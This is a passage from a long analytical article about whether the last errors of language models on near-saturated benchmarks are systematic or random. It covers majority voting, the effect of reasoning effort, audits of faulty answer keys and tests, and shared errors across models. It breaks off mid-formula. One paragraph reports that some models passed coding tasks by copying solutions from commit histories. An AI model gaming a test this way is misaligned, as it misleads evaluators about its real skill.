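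For the six language models, changing the order increased the share of questions with varying answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points over simple repetition, compared with about 26 for Jev. Most of the language models' variation therefore occurred even with the order fixed. Voting over the eight orders gained 5.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash, which changed its answers most often, and 0.5 points for GPT-6.1-sol.

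GPT-6.1-sol gave the same wrong answer in all eight orders on about 17% of the questions. It got about 28% wrong in the original order, so roughly three in five of its errors persisted through both random sampling and reordering.

Song and colleagues also tested the two Jev versions on 300 easier questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the general-knowledge test MMLU. The two versions averaged about 86% accuracy. One gave the same wrong answer in all eight orders on 23 questions and the other on 21, at least half the number of errors that each made in an average run. The remaining errors varied with the order, but a vote would not necessarily correct them.

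The researchers set all six language models to low reasoning effort, so some of the errors that persisted through eight attempts might disappear if the models reasoned for longer.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can change which answer a model finds most likely, so it can fix errors that voting cannot, but it can also create new ones. Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy on GPQA, but the highest setting is not always the best.

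For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, its report on the model's abilities and risks, shows a lower pass rate on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro at the highest reasoning setting, "max", than at the next one down. The company's system card for Fable and Mythos 5 shows a similar drop for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on another coding test, FrontierCode. The pass rates don't show whether the models consistently failed certain tasks at the highest setting or became less reliable on many tasks.

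*Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) compared effort settings on more than 150 web research tasks, which involved finding datasets, checking facts and extracting numbers.

| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 54.9% | 54.8% | −0.1 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 53.1% | 55.0% | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | −2.0 |
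| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | −1.5 |

Mühlbacher suggests that models with more effort to spend doubt good early findings and follow less and less useful sources. That is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The article was published by FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools and recommends low effort to its customers, and it reports no error bars or repeated runs. If each task were simply right or wrong and two runs gave different results on a fifth of 150 tasks, chance alone would give the difference between their scores a standard error of about 3.7 points. All four changes are smaller than that. (The article also describes GPT-5's loss as three points, twice the loss in its own table.)

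*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) uses a stricter test for "inverse scaling", which means that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. For right-or-wrong tasks, accuracy must fall by more than two percentage points and the confidence intervals must not overlap. None of the declines in Mühlbacher's article is clearly larger than two points, and the second condition can't be checked because the article gives no confidence intervals.

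In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer. The researchers therefore designed five main tasks to find out when longer reasoning does harm performance, and added 15 existing safety-related tasks. A decline on specially designed tasks shows that longer reasoning can make performance worse, but gives little evidence of how often it causes the last few errors on an ordinary test. Longer reasoning also caused little decline on older tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, so extra reasoning and extra model size seem to cause different failures.

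Even if longer reasoning reliably lowers accuracy, the added errors could be random or systematic. Ghosal and colleagues (2025) argue that extended thinking can lower accuracy by making a model's output more variable. Longer reasoning might instead lead a model to the same attractive wrong answer every time.

The same drop in accuracy can come from systematic or random errors. Suppose a model with low effort always answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly and always fails the other 40, and with high effort its accuracy falls from 96% to 94%. The model might now fail the same 20 additional questions in every run, or it might answer 100 of the questions it used to get right correctly in only 80% of runs. Either change adds 20 errors to an average run.

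Taking a majority vote over nine high-effort answers to each question would distinguish the two possibilities. Accuracy would stay at 94% if the extra errors are consistent, but would recover to 95.8% if the answers vary between right and wrong, because the vote would then be wrong on only about two of the 100 uncertain questions. The system cards and Mühlbacher's article compare total scores, so they don't show which of these happened.

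### Other reasons a curve can flatten

Even an exact voting curve doesn't determine what share of errors are systematic. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, proves this for questions with two possible answers. Let p be the success rate on a question. Increasing the number of votes from 2n + 1 to 2n + 3 changes the chance of a correct majority by

C(2n + 1, n + 1) × [p(1 − p)]^(n+1) × (2p − 1)

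where C(2n + 1, n + 1) is the number of ways to choose n + 1 items from 2n + 1. Replacing p with 1 − p reverses the sign of this expression but not its size. Equal numbers of questions with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore cancel out however many votes there are, and a question with p = 0.5 contributes no change at all.

System A always fails the same 5% of questions. A second system gets 10% of questions right half the time and always gets the others right. Both stay at 95% accuracy with any odd number of votes, so they have the same voting curve, although the second system would answer half of its failed questions correctly on a rerun.

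A plateau can also be temporary. As the number of votes grows, further changes in accuracy come increasingly from questions with success rates close to one half. If most of these rates are slightly above one half, accuracy may start rising again after a long flat stretch.

The samples may also be less independent than they appear. In an earlier version of their experiment, Chen and colleagues sent every request to GPT-4o-mini with the same random seed and got an average of only about two distinct responses per task. Without the fixed seed, they got about four. The number of tasks with at least one correct workflow rose from 133 to 139, although that increase could be due to chance. Someone who didn't check the seed could easily mistake the effect of this setting for a property of the model.

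Another possible cause is a poor method of choosing among the answers. A perfect selector would have fixed all 30 Qwen tasks where a correct workflow was available but didn't win, but a good selector is harder to build. Chen and colleagues tried a model that compared the three most popular workflows using descriptions of the tools. Over nine sets of samples, it corrected 90 wrong majority decisions but overturned 175 correct ones.

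Limits on tokens or time can make errors look systematic too. A model that needs 20,000 tokens to solve a problem will fail in every run if the evaluator cuts it off at 16,000. If a higher effort setting causes more runs to reach the limit, accuracy can fall even though the reasoning is sound. Evaluators should report how many runs they cut off at each setting, separately from runs that ended in a wrong answer.

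Errors in the answer key also flatten the curve. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer will score 98% at every level of computation.

A small test can hide a real improvement. A model with 97% accuracy fails about six questions on a 200-question test. If extra computation removed a third of its errors, the score would rise by one point, or two questions. Many people would call the accuracy curve flat, although removing a third of the errors could matter a great deal in practice.

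### The missing experiment

To find out what kind of error remains, researchers would need to measure the success rate on each question at several levels of computation. They would start with a test on which a current model scores above 95%, preferably one with at least 1,000 questions, and have people check the answer keys. The model would then answer each question independently perhaps 30 times at each reasoning setting, with a generous token limit. The researchers would save every answer, including the wrong ones, and count interrupted runs separately.

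Comparing settings in the same data would show the effect of longer reasoning, and drawing groups of answers from one setting would simulate voting with different numbers of samples. If a question's success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.1 at the highest setting and most of the wrong answers were the same, longer reasoning would have produced a consistent error. If the rate fell only to 0.5 and the wrong answers varied, the model would be wavering, and voting might recover the correct answer.

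The researchers should use half of the runs to select questions that got worse and the other half to measure how much worse they got. Otherwise they would tend to select questions on which the model did worse at the higher setting only by chance, and would overestimate the decline.

This would take 90,000 answers for 1,000 questions at three settings. Researchers could reduce that number by running every question ten times and adding more runs only where a failure appears. But a question with a success rate of 0.95 has about a 60% chance of producing no failures in ten runs, so they would also need to rerun a random sample of the questions that had no failures.

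No study from 2026 seems to have done all of this. Chen and colleagues came closest for repeated sampling. They varied the number of samples, repeated the procedure and had people check some of the errors, but they used small models with about 70% accuracy. Song and colleagues collected repeated answers from much newer models, but only at low effort. For longer reasoning, the 2025 experiments by Hägele and colleagues are still the closest. They combined repeated runs with several reasoning budgets, but they assumed that the answer keys were correct and reported how the budget affected total error, not success on each question. Any developer that already repeats its tests at each effort setting would have most of the necessary data.

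## Audits of test questions and their answer keys

If the answer key for a question is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer is marked wrong in every run. More runs won't reveal the problem, because the results look exactly like those of a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, so someone has to check the question itself.

### Ten wrong keys in a thousand questions

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 10 of 1,000 easy questions. A model always gives the true answer to those 10, and it answers each of the other 990 wrong in a small, random share of runs. The table shows what an evaluator who trusts the key would measure with right-or-wrong scoring.

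| Slip rate on the 990 sound questions | Real errors per run | False errors per run | Measured error-incoherence | Error-incoherence on the sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.5 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.2% | 2.0 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.998 |

The model's real errors are random in every row. But as the model improves, the ten false errors make up more of the total, so its errors seem to change from mostly random to mostly systematic. With e as the share of questions that have a wrong key and s as the slip rate on the rest,

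error-incoherence = (1 − e)s(1 − s) / [e + (1 − e)s]

When the key's error rate e and the model's slip rate s are both small, measured error-incoherence is close to s/(s + e), so it falls to about one half when the two rates are equal. If the model slips on 20% of questions, a 1% error rate in the key lowers error-incoherence only from 0.80 to 0.76.

Some faulty questions make a model's errors look random rather than systematic. If a question has two defensible answers and the model gives each in half of its runs, the evaluator will see a success rate of 0.5 and conclude that the model is guessing. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) reports a mathematics question with two options that were the same correct answer, typed with and without a space. A model that switched between them would be right every time but would look erratic. A wrong key can also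 hide an error if the model gives the same wrong answer.

### The result on easy questions

Wrong answer keys could partly explain the finding that larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. Hägele and colleagues measured this with the cross-entropy version of error-incoherence. In the example, that version shows almost the same fall, from about 0.83 at a slip rate of 5% to 0.17 at 0.2%.

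However, their other results suggest that wrong keys are not the whole explanation. In the example, squared bias hardly changes as the model improves, because nearly all of it comes from the ten wrong keys. Hägele and colleagues found that bias on the easy questions kept falling as the models grew, at a rate similar to that on the hard ones. So most of the bias in the smaller models must have come from mistakes that the larger models no longer made. Wrong keys could still account for much of the bias that remained in the largest model.

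Hägele and colleagues did not test this, and the question still seems to be open. Testing it should take little work, because fourteen experts have already re-annotated part of MMLU in a version called MMLU-Redux. Researchers could drop the questions with known faults from the existing data and recompute error-incoherence for each model size. If error-incoherence no longer fell with model size on the easy questions, faulty answer keys would be the likely cause of the original fall.

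An audit would need to check the hard groups too. Questions were grouped by reasoning length, so a simple question with a wrong key would probably stay in an easy group. But a question with missing information might end up in a hard group, because a model may reason at length as it searches for an interpretation that fits one of the options.

### Wrong labels on images

Image recognition researchers met this problem before language models were good enough for it to matter. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. Their method, confident learning, uses a model's predictions on examples it was not trained on to estimate how often examples of one class carry the label of another. It then flags the examples for which the predictions most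 strongly favor a different label.

Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong by this standard, which gave an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the datasets. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the researchers found 2,916 wrong labels among 50,000 images, or about 6%.

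They then checked what the method had missed. Experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class, except for 66 classes with no flagged images. They found faults in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Because about nine in ten images were unflagged, the estimate for all of ImageNet rose from 6% to around 20%. Two labels applied to more than half of the faulty unflagged images, and only 3.2% of all unflagged images reviewed clearly needed a different single label.

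Northcutt and colleagues found that models can reproduce wrong labels. On the ImageNet images whose labels they could correct, the large network NASNet ranked first of 34 models under the original labels but 29th under the corrected ones. The small network ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn the labellers' habitual mistakes. But some of the reversal may come from how the images were selected. They used the predictions of another small network, ResNet-50, to find the images and kept those where people agreed with it. This favours models that resemble ResNet-50.

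*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examines every mistake that ViT-3B, a very accurate image model, made on about 20,000 ImageNet images. An earlier panel had listed all the acceptable labels it could find for each image. The model was right on 96.3% of the images and made 676 apparent mistakes.

A panel of five reviewed these mistakes and discussed predictions they disagreed on. In one case, they identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the model had correctly called a yellow car a taxi. The panel judged 298 of the 676 cases (44%) to be correct, unclear or affected by a faulty label, which raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%.

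The other 378 were real mistakes, and the panel rated about 41% of these as "major", meaning the error would be obvious to anyone who understood the classes. The panel found no consistent pattern in which classes the model confused. Most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice, and the most common came up five times.

These are real errors with no obvious common cause, but that does not make them random in the sense of varying between runs. An image classifier of this kind normally assigns the same label to the same picture every time.

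### Old tests that models had almost mastered

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) did similar work for language models. They took all or part of fifteen older tests and tried to produce "platinum" versions on which a perfect score is possible. Developers had largely stopped using most of the original tests because scores were so high.

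The auditors gave the questions to a range of leading models from before February 2025 and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to twenty. For a test of yes-or-no questions about pictures, they relabelled every question they kept.

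The table shows five of the tests. "Faulty" includes both corrected and removed questions, and the last column is an average over the models.

| Test | Questions sampled | Faulty | Share of apparent errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 300 | 30 | 77% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 200 | 30 | 75% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 10% |
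| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |

On eight of the fourteen tests with such figures, faults in the tests caused more than half of the apparent errors. But the share varies widely, and on the high-school mathematics questions almost all of the apparent errors were real. It is therefore not safe to assume that the last few errors on a saturated test are label noise.

Real failures also remained on the easiest material. OpenAI's o1, at high reasoning effort, had the best overall score but got two of the 274 cleaned GSM8K questions and five of the 195 cleaned Winograd questions wrong. In one Winograd question, someone stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to identify "it" as the coffee.

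Some of the failures followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small usually named the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and each of the three models failed over 85% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that came out exactly. When asked how many six-seat buses are needed for 4,422 students, it calculated 737 and then rounded up to 738. It did this more often when the correct answer had few divisors, and in 20% of cases when the correct answer was prime.

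The rounding mistake might affect the same fifth of prime-number questions in every run, or it might affect each question in a fifth of runs. When the failure rate is above 85%, the errors can vary less between runs, because most of those questions must fail in most runs. The paper reports error counts but not success rates for individual questions, so it shows that the remaining errors are real but not how many would disappear on a rerun.

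A faulty question often produces no error. Cleaning GSM8K lowered the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so the 27 faulty questions caused only about five errors per model. On the other 22 or so, a typical model gave the answer the question's author intended. The example with ten wrong keys is therefore an extreme case, and the number of faulty questions in a test overstates how many produce errors that look systematic.

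### Finding bad keys from the answers of many models

Checking thousands of questions by hand is expensive, so Land and Bikel tried to find bad answer keys from the pattern of models' answers. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 questions in seven benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice tests of mathematics or science, and the other four tested whether a model can pick the best of several responses to a request.

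Their method uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. It estimates an ability θ for each model and several properties of each question, and predicts the chance that the model's answer matches the key:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates weak from strong models. The constant c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for instance by guessing, and d is the chance that an extremely strong model does. The value of d should be close to 1 for a sound question and low for a question with a wrong key, because stronger models should match a wrong key less often.

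For each question, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flagged the 874 questions for which d = 0 explained the answers better, about 5% of those they could analyse.

To check the flags, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read arguments from models that agreed and disagreed with each key and decide which side was right. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, it judged some to be a matter of taste and 95% of the rest to have a wrong key. It judged 81% of all 874 flagged questions to have a wrong key or be a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. The researchers also read the most suspicious questions themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many faults accurately but sometimes judged a key correct when the question had no single best answer.

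Several faults came from older tests. One question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path as it falls. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the key became 198.7 metres when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro, and JudgeBench, a test of models that grade answers, copied the wrong key. A GSM8K problem asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the key is 150, and 240 is not among the options in the multiple-choice version.

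Such clear cases were rare in GSM8K, the school mathematics test. Land and Bikel's method flagged only five of the 1,296 questions it analysed (0.4%), whereas Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 9% of their sample. The figures are not directly comparable, because Vendrow and colleagues removed any question they considered badly written, while Land and Bikel flagged questions on which stronger models tend to move away from the key. The multiple-choice format may also have steered models towards the intended reading. The lower figure may be more relevant to studying residual errors, because it counts the questions most likely to make a strong model appear to err systematically.

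### The last questions in GPQA Diamond

The method cannot distinguish a wrong answer key from a mistake that strong models share, as Land and Bikel acknowledge. Their results on GPQA Diamond, the hardest and most carefully checked part of the GPQA science test, show why this limitation matters. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly.

The method flagged six of the 165 questions. One asks which of four molecules has a certain symmetry, and another asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in two stars. On these six, weaker models seemed to answer almost at random, while stronger ones tended to agree on an answer that differed from the key. People without expert knowledge can't reliably judge the keys, so Land and Bikel assumed the keys were right and counted the flags as false alarms. They suggest that the models were misled by wrong options that the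 question writers had designed to look plausible.

That may be true, but they did not have experts check the six keys. A model with 95% accuracy would miss about eight of the 165 questions. If it gave the same answers as the other strong models on all six flagged questions, six of those errors would be real only if the keys are correct. Even a test written by experts can need many corrections. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

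### Software tests that reject good solutions

Programming benchmarks use automatic tests instead of an answer key, and those tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 500 programming tasks that Hägele and colleagues used. Software engineers had already selected these tasks from a set of 1,699 to remove faulty ones, with three people reviewing each task.

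OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its model o3 had often failed in 64 independent runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Many of o3's repeated failures, which an evaluator would have attributed to a persistent weakness in the model, came at least partly from the tests.

Some of the bias that Hägele and colleagues measured on SWE-bench therefore probably came from the tests as well. Their effect on variance is harder to predict. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions will reject nearly every attempt. But if a vague task allows two sensible solutions and the test accepts only one, a model that sometimes writes one and sometimes the other will appear to fail at random. Differences between the computers that run the tests can also cause occasional failures.

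OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew that recommendation after a second audit. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI flagged likely faults with an automated pipeline that read the models' attempts and the records of their failures.

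OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 75 or so of the broken tasks, around a third of them.

A model that passes a broken task may have guessed what the vague task required, or it may have known the original solution. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. A model that passes in this way gets credit for something other than programming skill, and an audit limited to failures would never examine its answer.

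### Excusing real mistakes

Most of these audits began with questions that models had failed. This is efficient, but it mainly finds faults that make a model look worse than it is. If a wrong key matches a wrong answer that every model gives, nobody reviews the question. Vasudevan et al. and Vendrow et al. acknowledge this gap.

Label corrections depend on which model's mistakes the reviewers examine, which puts models they haven't reviewed at a disadvantage. Vasudevan and colleagues corrected the labels using ViT-3B's mistakes, then tested a second model, Greedy Soups, which scored 98.1%. It made 198 apparent mistakes that nobody had reviewed before. The panel decided that 92 of these were correct predictions or involved faulty labels, which raised the score to 98.6%.

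Training on similar data can also teach a model to agree with bad keys. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model trained to rate responses, agreed with 78% of the suspicious keys on the tests of response quality, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the test questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. Land and Bikel can't tell which, because the training data is not public.

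Using models to judge the keys is also risky because the judge may make the same mistakes as the model under test. Suppose a model fails 20 of 1,000 questions in every run, ten because the keys are wrong and ten because of real mistakes. It also makes about ten random errors per run, spread thinly over the other questions. Its error-incoherence is about one third before an audit. A perfect audit would remove the ten errors caused by wrong keys and raise it to about one half.

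Suppose the judge makes five of the model's ten real mistakes too, and changes those keys as well. Error-incoherence rises to about two thirds, so the model seems more accurate than it is and its errors seem less systematic than they are. The audit has also put five wrong answers into the key. A better model that answers those questions correctly will seem to make five systematic errors.

Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models and repeated the analysis to check whether its own answers had produced the agreement between the flags and its verdicts. The ranking of suspicious questions hardly changed, so they had not. The test can't rule out a mistake that many strong models share, however. Land and Bikel recommend that people review the flagged questions rather than treat the flags as corrections.

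Experts who correct answer keys also make mistakes. On the 100 high-school mathematics questions that both groups checked, Vendrow and colleagues disagreed with MMLU-Redux on one, finding that an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. If that rate applied to a whole test, the corrections alone would add about as many wrong keys as in the example of 1,000 questions.

The best protection is to review a random sample of the questions that models passed as well as the ones they failed, as Northcutt and colleagues did with unflagged images. The reviewers should not know which answer came from the model and which from the key. The sample has to be fairly large when models are highly accurate. If reviewers find no faults in 100 randomly chosen questions, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), which is enough to account for every apparent error of a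 model that scores 97%. Lowering that limit to 1% requires about 300 questions with no faults.

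## Comparisons between models

Sampling noise in one system is independent of sampling noise in another, so chance is unlikely to explain an error that several independently built systems share. If three unrelated models each failed a random 5% of questions, all three would fail the same question only about once in 8,000 questions. Comparing models also helps predict whether a second model could correct the first one's mistakes.

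### From shared errors to repeatable ones

Errors that two models share may still not recur when the test is rerun. Suppose two models each fail the same ten of 100 questions half the time, independently of each other, and never fail the other 90, as in the earlier example of a single model with 95% accuracy. On average, both models fail 2.5 of the same questions per test, ten times as many as two models with this accuracy and unrelated errors would. The overlap arises only because the same questions are hard for both. On a rerun, each model would still answer about half of the questions it had failed correctly.

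The correlation between models does limit how random their errors can be. Let r be the correlation between the right-or-wrong results of two models that each answer once, and let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between two runs of each model. If the models sample independently, r can only come from success rates that rise and fall together across questions. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on how strongly two quantities can vary together, then gives

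r ≤ √(ρ₁ρ₂)

In the example, all three correlations are 0.47.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) measured r for 15 current models on 480 questions from four older tests. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3%. The average r was 0.46, so the average ρ must be at least that high, and a rerun would fix at most about 54% of an average model's failures. The true share could be much lower, because a model can also repeat errors that no other model makes.

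### Agreement on wrong answers

Two models that give the same wrong answer have more in common than two that only get the same question wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. Models that guessed evenly among the wrong options would agree on 1/(k − 1) of these questions, where k is the number of options.

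On 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. On 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. All the pairs on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of those on the second agreed more often than expected by chance.

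This measure ignores how often two models fail the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed one that also takes this into account, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA builds on error consistency, which is the kappa used earlier for repeated runs on the spiral pictures, applied to two models. Both measures divide agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, but CAPA counts two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same.

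To get the observed agreement on a question, Goel and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the products. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

CAPA is 0 for two models that agree only as often as independent models with their accuracies would. If two models each fail five of 100 four-option questions, with three failures in common, CAPA is 0.59 when they choose the same wrong option on all three and 0.28 when they choose different wrong options. Error consistency is 0.58 in both cases.

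Neither measure corrects for every incidental cause of agreement. Chance agreement is calculated in both as if wrong answers were spread evenly over the wrong options, so one attractive wrong option is enough to raise the result. CAPA also rises when some questions are harder than others for both models.

### Accuracy and similarity

Both groups found that better models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues report that CAPA rises as popular leading models become more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of accuracy while holding other features of a pair fixed, such as whether the same company made both models. On HELM, their estimates imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of the questions both get wrong, and that two models one standard deviation more accurate agree on about 74%. On the Hugging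 Face leaderboard, the corresponding estimates are about 40% and 45%.

Part of this rise may come from the questions instead of the models. Suppose the earlier test of 1,000 questions, ten of which are keyed to a wrong answer, has four options per question. Every model gives the true answer to those ten questions. On the other 990, each model's errors are random, independent of the other models' errors, and spread evenly over the wrong options.

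| Slip rate on the 990 sound questions | Questions both models get "wrong" | Agreement when both are wrong | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.1 | 40% | 0.03 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 87% | 0.16 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 99% | 0.50 |

The models' real errors are unrelated in every row, but both measures rise steeply with accuracy because the ten wrong answer keys again make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Ten questions on which every model picked the same wrong option would have the same effect. A rise in similarity is therefore good evidence that the remaining errors are less random, but weaker evidence that the models have become more alike.

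Simpler measures, such as the share of questions that both models fail, depend even more on accuracy. Two models with 70% accuracy and independent errors both fail 9% of questions, while two identical models with 95% accuracy both fail only 5%, so the independent pair looks more alike by this measure.

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) gave 30 models the same MMLU-Pro questions, formed all 31,900 possible groups of two to four models, and calculated five measures of diversity for each group. One measure was the share of questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, averaged over the pairs in a group. Among groups of three, its rank correlation with the average error rate was 0.991, so ranking groups by this measure of diversity was nearly the same as ranking them by error rate.

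He then compared each measure with the gain from voting, meaning the accuracy of a majority vote minus that of the group's best member. For the same measure, the correlation with this gain was −0.65, which would suggest that diversity does harm. The correlation was +0.34 after he controlled for the best and average accuracy in the group, and +0.09 with a more flexible control. Because the result depends so much on the method of adjustment, it is weak evidence about the effect of diversity.

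Only the share of questions that both members of a pair failed kept a consistent link. More shared failures went with a smaller gain from voting, with a correlation of −0.43 after the same adjustment for accuracy. The link was much weaker on hard questions, at about −0.2. This measure and plain disagreement are also two sides of one quantity, because for any pair

average error rate = share both fail + ½ × share only one fails

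Once the average error rate is fixed, more disagreement necessarily means fewer shared failures, so the two can't count as separate pieces of evidence.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro. In every pair, the two models chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. The median excess was 13 standard deviations, but this number grows with the size of the test. If two models both missed the same 4,600 ten-option questions, an excess of 13 standard deviations would mean they agreed on the wrong option only about six percentage points more often than chance.

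All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of the models on a typical question. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly from there to 100%. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, but six of those questions had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. Bradley considers such faults exceptional, and the models disagreed about the answer on most of the 160 questions.

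*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate at 90.5%, with 29 errors. Only five questions were missed by all 15 models, so each of the other 24 questions Gemini missed was answered correctly by at least one other model.

Of the five questions that every model got wrong, two had "both" or "none" as the correct option, which the models tended to pass over in favour of a concrete answer. Another asked about a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Manrique and colleagues describe one of the remaining two as ambiguous and the other as a matter of contested doctrine. At least one of the five failures, and perhaps three, therefore reflects a problem with the question more than a weakness in the models.

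When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the errors are shared misconceptions rather than noise. However, the figure needs a better baseline than one in three. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is always 100% when only one model fails, and it averages 67% when two models fail and guess randomly among three wrong options.

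The paper also found that models group together by ability rather than by developer, since Claude Opus 4.5 resembled Gemini more than it resembled Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it measured resemblance by how often two models chose the same option, right or wrong. Two models with 90% accuracy must agree on at least 80% of the questions, so accurate models would end up in one group even if their errors had nothing in common.

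In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied fast models that choose an AI agent's next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. Their test has 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service and similar settings. For each situation, a system picked an action and separately answered factual questions, such as what the agent was carrying. The researchers then counted how often a system got every fact right but chose a wrong action.

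All 14 systems with accuracy above 50% failed in this way on the same 141 states. The number of such states expected by chance, estimated by shuffling each system's failures among similar states, was zero. States where at least seven of the 14 systems failed accounted for 56% of all these failures, compared with 16% after shuffling.

Many of these errors also recur when the same system is run again. The researchers reran Jev, the commercial model that assigns probabilities to options, on 2,783 states five days later, and it made the same choice on 96.3% of them. It got about 19% of these states wrong, so at least four in five of its errors must have recurred.

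The 14 systems are not fully independent. Six use or adapt the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, two more use versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and three use versions of Gemma 4. Even so, systems from both the Qwen and Gemma families fail on the 141 states, as do two commercial systems. GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, chose correctly on 40% of these states, compared with 88% of all states. So a current model can solve many of the shared failures.

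### Voting across different models

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a shared-factor model to explain why adding more models to a vote eventually stops helping. For true-or-false questions, each model j gets a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √λ × U + √(1 − λ) × ξ_j

U and ξ_j are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. U describes how easy the question is and is the same for all models, and ξ_j is specific to model j. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the scores of two models. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold t = Φ⁻¹(ε), where ε is the model's error rate and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x.

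If the number of models grows without limit, the individual terms cancel out and the vote depends only on U. Given U, a single model errs with a probability above one half exactly when √λ × U is less than t. The majority is then wrong, so

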